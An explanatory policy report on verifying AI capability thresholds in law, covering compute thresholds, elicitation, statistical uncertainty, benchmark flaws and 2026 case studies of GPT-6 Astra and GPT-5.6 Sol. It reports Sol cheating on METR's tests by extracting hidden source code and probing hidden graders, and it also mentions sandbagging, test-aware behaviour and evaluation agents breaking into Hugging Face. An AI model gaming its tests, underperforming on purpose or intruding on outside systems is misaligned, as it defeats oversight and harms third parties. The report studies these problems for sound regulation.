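# Verifying capability thresholds in AI law when developers perform the measurement

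## How a model is measured against a capability threshold

Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe and the United States attach a duty, a safeguard or a ban to dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. Under most of these laws, the developer, the company that built the model and hopes to sell it, has to find out whether the model has such an ability.

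A *capability threshold* is the stated level of ability at which the legal consequence begins. Laws also use a *compute threshold*, which is a number of training operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while the model learns from data. A *coverage threshold* determines which developers a law covers, based on their compute, revenue or spending. A single statute can use a revenue figure to exempt small firms, a compute figure to trigger a duty to test, and a description of a dangerous ability to trigger a duty to add safeguards.

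Lawmakers concerned about a model's capabilities often regulate the compute used to train it instead. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why. Anyone who knows the chips and the running time can calculate the total. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand of them a year. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The cloud companies that rent out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold also generally serves the law's purpose, because it produces a weaker model.

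Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, and work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as a first filter and capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give compute and capability tests the same roles. In theory they would prefer to regulate the estimated likelihood and severity of harm directly, but they consider such estimates too unreliable to base decisions on yet.

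Compute measurements are also self-reported. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures from developers, with no independent technical check. But a large training run at least leaves traces in power consumption and cloud bills, while a capability leaves no trace until someone tests for it.

### From the model to the finding

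The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes their usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Outsiders learn about that procedure mostly from what the developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, because published reports often left out basic details of method.

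Measurement starts with defining the ability to be tested. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, so developers and the experts they consult write a threat scenario specifying who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and what a model might supply. If the experts think poor laboratory skills stop novices, the test should measure whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory procedures. Unless a statute fixes the scenario, the developer controls it. Outsiders who can read the scenario can criticise it, but they may not think of what it omits. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but still helps an attacker in a way nobody tested.

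The developer then chooses the tasks. The least demanding method compares the new model with an older one, already judged safe, on standard sets of questions, which takes days. A test of one bottleneck skill can take a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold. In the most realistic method, novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the Forum doubts that developers have the resources to do this for every model. The developer also picks the number of tasks and their format. For example, OpenAI turned a public set of multiple-choice laboratory questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them. If the question set is private, they may see only one redacted sample.

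The developer then chooses which version of the model to test. The options include snapshots from different points in training, versions that refuse dangerous requests, and versions with most of the refusals removed. A refusal can look like an inability, so testing a version with safeguards may understate what an attacker would get after breaking them. Removing the safeguards can also damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests than the version without them, and they recommend testing both. Outsiders can usually test only the product on sale, and must rely on the developer's account of how close it is to the version in the report.

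Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. It includes the prompts, the number of attempts, extra training, and the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect with an imaginary model that averages 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the best of five answers counts. In a separate example from their paper, an imaginary developer rules out a dangerous ability at any score below 60%. Under that rule, the set-up alone would decide whether the ability is ruled out for the first model. Outsiders can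 read a description of the elicitation, if there is one, but can't easily tell whether more effort would have improved the model's performance.

Scoring often requires judgment. Open-ended answers need a grader, either a panel of experts or another model, and the developer selects the grader and writes the marking guide. A guide that rejects correct answers because they use unexpected units will understate the model's ability. Automated graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. The answers may be too dangerous to publish, so the useful evidence for an outsider is how often independent graders agreed.

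Evaluators use a decision rule to turn a model's scores into a finding about its capability. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for security risks, describes one such rule. Irregular sorts tasks by difficulty, runs the model on each one several times, and finds the difficulty at which the model's success rate drops to a preset figure, such as 10%. That difficulty is the model's level. If the preset figure were 50%, the same results would put the model at a lower level.

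A developer that chooses which figure to report after seeing the results can choose the one that supports the finding it wants. Pre-specification guards against this by fixing the test, the outcome measure and the analysis before anyone sees a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering the protocol, the decision criteria and the deviations that evaluators may make. The Forum is less enthusiastic about registration. It accepts that registration discourages searching for a convenient result, but argues that evaluators often discover the flaws in a new test only while running it, and that a rigid plan would prevent them from fixing those flaws. Publishing dated amendments to the plan would address much of that objection.

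Finally, the developer publishes a report with the model, usually a *system card*, that gives test results and safety judgements. By then, the people who ran the tests have often handed the results to others in the company, who made the decision. Outsiders see the conclusion those people reached. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that developers disclose any notable disagreement over the results and how much time they allowed for interpreting them before release.

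### Twenty-one tasks out of fifty

Suppose a legal duty begins when a model can solve 50% of a certain kind of task. The developer sets 50 tasks and the model solves 21, or 42%. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the textbook formula for a 95% interval shows by how much:

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) = 0.42 ± 0.14

The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 56%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty for language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the textbook formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When the measured rate is near the middle of the scale, as it is here, a better formula moves the ends of the interval by only about a percentage point. The textbook formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. If a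 model fails all 50 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true success rate is certainly zero, although a rate of 7% would still be compatible with the result.

Whether the duty applies at 42% depends on who has to carry the doubt.

| Rule | The duty applies if the model solves | Result at 21 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The bare score decides | 25 or more | No duty |
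| The developer must show that the whole interval lies below 50% | 19 or more | Duty |
| The regulator must show that the whole interval lies above 50% | 32 or more | No duty |

Between 19 and 31 solved tasks, the finding therefore depends on the legal rule as much as on the model. Factories have the same difficulty when they approve a production process from a sample of parts. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) shows that when the true quality is exactly at the threshold, a simple pass-or-fail rule approves the process about half the time, even with a larger sample. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) notes that manufacturers widely use rules that compare the threshold with the cautious end of the interval rather than the score. For a dangerous capability, the cautious end is the upper one, so uncertainty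 counts against the developer.

The choice also affects how developers design their tests. If uncertainty counts against the developer, a longer test helps it, because the same 42% score on 200 tasks would lower the upper end of the interval to about 49% and the duty would no longer apply. If uncertainty counts against the regulator, a short test helps the developer, because the model would have to solve nine of ten tasks before the lower end exceeded 50%.

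The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were selected. None of these calculations account for elicitation, and a better harness might have raised the score by more than the interval's width.

### One attempt or ten

A second model succeeds in 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. That puts it well below a 50% threshold with one attempt and far above it with ten. With ten attempts, even a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would cross the threshold.

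Independence is a strong assumption. A model might instead solve the same fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. Its average would also be 20%, and it would stay at 20% with ten attempts per task. A developer that ran each task once couldn't tell the two models apart.

A statute worded as "can perform the task" doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets, and the sensible number depends on the harm. Someone attacking a server can often try ten times and will notice when an attempt works, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is correct. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a model's maximum score may deserve extra weight in dangerous fields, because a single harmful answer could have serious consequences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators set several attempt limits in advance and report the result at each. The legislature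 would still have to choose which of those results determines whether a model meets the threshold.

### Why a developer may want a high score, a low score or none

A high score helps a developer sell its model, because customers pay for ability. But when a legal duty or ban depends on the score, the developer can save money and avoid delay if the score is low. Both incentives may apply to the same skill, since a model that finds bugs well for paying programmers will also find them for an attacker.

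Evidence of inflated scores is easier to find than evidence of understated ones. McCaslin and colleagues report that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated results. As an example of scores that may be too low, they describe reports that gave results only for models with safeguards already applied. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could go further by choosing favourable tests, or by building a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the underlying skill. Results can also be skewed without fraud. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies under pressure to deploy design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and put less effort into looking for failures. In a capability test, that could mean stopping elicitation early.

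A developer can also decline to test. The Forum describes a practice in which some developers exempt a model from the full assessment if its training compute falls below a level set internally, unless it has some specialised ability. They typically also exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited testing effort, but it becomes a problem under a law whose duty starts only when the developer knows, or has found, that its model crossed the capability threshold. Under such a law, a careful test creates more legal risk for the developer than a weak one, and skipping the test leaves no result that could trigger the duty.

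Rewriting the law to cover what a model can do, regardless of what the developer knows, would in principle remove the incentive to avoid testing. A regulator would still have to measure the model itself to prove a breach. The law could instead require testing, or treat an untested model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. Either approach needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a capability test. A compute threshold is valuable for this purpose, even if it tracks danger poorly. It can force a developer to test a model but not to test it thoroughly, and Heim and Koessler stress how difficult it is to prove that a model lacks an ability.

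### What "verified" can mean

An outside check on the developer's result could answer any of four questions, and they call for different work.

To confirm that a developer ran the test it reported, a verifier needs the logs, a chance to rerun some of the tests, and proof that the tested model is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels, from a few weeks' work with limited access up to continuous inspection meant to detect deliberate deception. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the next level, the audit lasts months, and the auditor reruns internal tests and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one. This can catch a company that reported only its favourable results, but it could miss a training run the company never disclosed.

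The verifier has to judge whether the tasks measure the ability that the law names, which takes expertise in biology or computer security and access to the tasks themselves. Full disclosure helps but isn't enough, because, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a report can satisfy their standard while describing highly flawed evaluations. The Forum concedes that developers and researchers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure.

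A developer's test may understate what a model can do. Repeating the test with the same prompts will reproduce any weakness in them, so the verifier has to attempt better elicitation. The verifier may also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms. Brundage and colleagues accept that their shortest audits would miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish a capability score as a lower bound, together with the test conditions, and that independent parties should have the resources to try for a higher score.

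*Did the developer draw the right conclusion?* Two people can agree that the model solved 21 tasks and disagree about whether the duty applies. The verifier needs the decision rule, the date on which the developer fixed it, and some authority for deciding which side uncertainty counts against. In a sample finding that Brundage and colleagues give for a months-long audit, the auditor has reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. That finding could be true even if the company chose its tasks badly, used poor prompts and had a rule that allowed the release of any model scoring under 90%.

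## Two models whose scores depended on the testing method

In 2026, two OpenAI models each got several scores on a single test, far enough apart to support opposite legal findings. Outside non-profits ran both tests and published their methods, so neither case depends on a developer hiding a bad result.

### GPT-6 Astra and the puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then win a series of levels that get harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

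ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. Because the score measures efficiency as well as completion, a model that wins every level but uses about 12% more actions than the human baseline on each one scores 80%.

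The average person doesn't score 100%, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A law that set its threshold at "human-level performance" on this benchmark could mean either figure.

A long game also tests memory, and ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that handle memory differently. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which written notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses earlier material when the conversation gets long.

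OpenAI had argued for those features in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

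ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched the model. The rows show reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
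| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models because the Standard harness gives them all the same interface. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with the other figure, claiming that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. A footnote explains that OpenAI changed two settings to better match real-world use. The comparison table puts 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like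 comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same mismatched comparison.

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back and date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to describe Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

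Special harnesses warrant suspicion. In ARC Prize's early testing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that outside researchers had built. On another game it scored 0% both ways. The strategies the researchers had built into the harness didn't carry over. But keeping a model's reasoning between moves isn't a strategy for a particular game, and The Next Web notes that any developer can switch on the same features through OpenAI's documented interface. The Standard harness seems the better choice for ranking companies, and the Provider Adapter harness for measuring what a paying customer can get Astra to do.

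Suppose a statute imposed a duty on any model that scores at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. This is only an illustration, since the games don't test for anything dangerous, and OpenAI classed Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk on other evidence. At all six effort settings, the duty would apply to Astra when tested with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the Standard harness. Both sides would have accurate figures from the same day. OpenAI's lawyers could cite ARC Prize's view that the Standard harness gives the fair comparison, and the regulator could cite OpenAI's own launch announcement.

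Specifying "as tested by ARC Prize" wouldn't determine which result counts, because ARC Prize now reports both. ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, caps spending at $10,000 per run, yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000. The policy bases each score on a single run, which doesn't show how much the score would vary if ARC Prize repeated the test. The relative difficulty of the game sets is also unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while the November policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set used for Astra's scores.

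### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do the tasks, and records how long they take. A task that experts typically finish in two hours counts as a two-hour task, however quickly the model works. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

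METR fits a curve to those results. METR (2026), in a March review of its own statistical choices, gives a formula that simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task of length *t*. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5. A legislature that wanted to regulate models able to do a day's work "reliably" would have to specify a success rate.

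In June 2026 METR used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated. In its report on Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

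METR's standard practice is to mark a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

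A made-up example shows how the success rate depends on the rule for counting cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. At 30%, the curve falls below one half before it reaches the long tasks, but at 80% it is still well above one half there, so the formula has to extend it past the longest task to find where it crosses.

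That extension can go very far, because METR has few long tasks. The version of the test used on Sol has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. Both the 71-hour and the 270-hour figures therefore describe tasks longer than any that Sol attempted. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

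METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure is the easiest to defend because it follows METR's usual rule and stays within the range of the tasks. But it counts every cheating attempt as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with software engineering it didn't do. If a statute is about breaking into computer systems, however, a model that extracts hidden source code has shown something close to the relevant ability, and recording a failure would make no sense.

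Suppose a duty began at 40 hours, an ordinary working week. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's estimate would fall below that threshold, though the interval reaches up to it. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate would be above the threshold, but the interval would start at 13 hours. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be well above it. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer that wrote its own instructions could change the result without changing the model or the tasks.

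METR still judged that Sol didn't reach the "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, because other benchmark scores and the long-run trend suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. That judgement seems sensible, but OpenAI had supplied the other benchmark scores, and a statute that named only the time horizon would have given METR no authority to use them.

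A newer version of the test has eased the shortage of long tasks. METR's update, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models, including Astra, at about a working week and says it doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the horizon would grow from ten hours to 40 in a little over seven months, and a legislature could easily take longer than that to amend a statute.

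Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results vary by type of work even among tasks with clear answers. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research work. A statute that defined a threshold as "tasks that take a person a week" would therefore have to specify which tasks.

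### Errors in the tests

Benchmarks also contain mistakes in the tasks themselves, and evaluators keep finding them after people have started to rely on the scores.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, but the two faults don't cancel, because a model that had memorised the accepted answers could pass a problem that a more capable model failed. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, which would have been a problem for any statute that used it to define that ability.

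FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also needed corrections. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, published a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. If a law had set its threshold at 25 solved problems in that tier, the required score would have risen from 50% to 58%. A threshold set at 50% could have stayed the same, but scores from before and after the correction would not be comparable.

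Published results can also change while the test stays the same. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered metrics. One was the FrontierMath score of a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. If the legal threshold were 80%, the model would have been above it, then below it, then above it again. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI doesn't think such changes are necessarily gaming, but he suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

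METR found that an unnecessary term in its curve-fitting had made the curves too shallow, and correcting the error in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate, so the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

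METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because success on the easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Under a law with a ten-hour threshold, a developer could have escaped the duty by fixing its model's careless mistakes on short tasks, without making it worse at long ones.

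Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an error-free test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### What a legal test would have to fix in advance

A statute that named one of these benchmarks would have to specify the version. If it specified the version that existed when the law passed, courts would have to apply a test with known errors. If it specified the current version, a private organisation could change the legal threshold by correcting its questions, without a vote in the legislature. Some benchmarks also stop being useful very quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9% less than six months later. METR (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, four months before the Sol evaluation. The law would need to name someone who can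 replace a test that is no longer useful, and to specify whether a model's duties continue in the meantime. For a dangerous ability they should probably continue, because otherwise the strongest models would be the first to be freed from those duties when a test failed.

The harness is harder to specify. Writing a particular one into law would make scores comparable, but developers would keep improving the software they sell, and the legal test would fall further behind what customers can do. It may be better to set a rule for choosing the harness. For example, the law could require the highest score from any configuration that a customer can assemble from documented features, within a stated budget and number of attempts. The rule would also have to cover tools and reasoning effort. Astra's score in the Standard harness was lower at low effort than with no reasoning, so an evaluator can't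 assume that one setting will produce the best result.

The twelve Astra runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total at the prices ARC Prize reported. A large developer could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a non-profit that wants to spend no more than $10,000 on a run. The law would therefore have to specify who pays for testing more configurations, or evaluators may stop at the first one they can afford.

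Handling cheating also requires a written rule, including who reviews suspicious attempts and what evidence they need. METR flags these attempts with automated searches and has several people check them. A regulator could adopt that process and require results under all three scoring rules, but it would still have to choose which one is decisive. If too few honest attempts remain on the long tasks, the rule could require replacement tasks or treat the result as inconclusive. The rule also needs to be specified before testing, like the analysis in a drug trial.

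Finally, the law needs to specify the success rate, the formula and how to handle results outside the tested range. If a test's longest task takes less than 30 hours, a time horizon of 270 hours relies on a guess about the shape of the curve beyond that range. A legislature could still act on such a guess if the danger were serious enough, but it should state explicitly in the statute that an unreliable high result triggers the duty until someone builds a longer test.

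## How OpenAI and Anthropic judge their models against their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a frontier AI framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a model acquires them. Some US states now require large developers to publish one. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. In 2026, both companies declared that their models had crossed some of these thresholds but not others.

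### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

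In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. A hardened system is one with strong defences. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

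These definitions contain no numbers, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong the defences must be. OpenAI has also restated them loosely. In a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, it described High as including the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to what the framework reserves for Critical.

OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. The scores don't settle whether it has, because the framework leaves that to "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. It may ask outside experts for their opinion but doesn't have to. The company's leadership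 makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

### Four weeks from doubt to release

OpenAI first applied the Critical label to GPT-6 Astra. At first, it made only a weaker claim: on 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it could use tools. In effect, OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for caution. It didn't need to wait for a firm finding because its framework calls for extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach Critical.

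On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

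The label didn't cause all of this. Agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI says it ordered the two-week pause after that incident to secure its training systems. Astra wasn't involved. The delays are evidence that OpenAI will make large sacrifices for safety, but it would probably have made some of them without any threshold.

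OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

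Ordinary customers therefore got a restricted product. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack, while the version for approved security workers completed 92%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

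It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. This complied with the framework if the new controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. It published a summary of the safeguards but kept the full report private, partly because the details could help attackers.

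### The evidence for the Critical finding

Astra's most striking cyber result was among the weakest evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-days while doing it.

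Tests on real software were more persuasive. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told the supervising experts not to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

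Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra did better on the "hard" ones (39%) than on the "medium" ones (30%), so the predictions weren't a very good guide to what is difficult for a model.

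The two sets of tests may not conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and a team of helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. The companies may also define "hardened" differently. Both withhold details of their targets because some of the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI adopted the reading of its threshold that was less convenient for it, which is good evidence that a developer can apply its own threshold honestly. It could have used Irregular's result to argue that its model didn't meet the threshold, or argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. Circumstances made the choice easier, since OpenAI was under scrutiny over Hugging Face and a reputation for unmatched cyber skill may attract some customers.

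OpenAI and Irregular also reported the flaws to the outside organisations that maintain the affected software, which can confirm that the flaws are real. A developer has no comparable evidence to share when it decides that a model *hasn't* crossed a threshold.

### Where OpenAI found that Astra fell short

OpenAI classed Astra as High in biology and chemistry, and gave more weight to biology because the potential harm is greater. The High threshold concerns helping novices make known weapons. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

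| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

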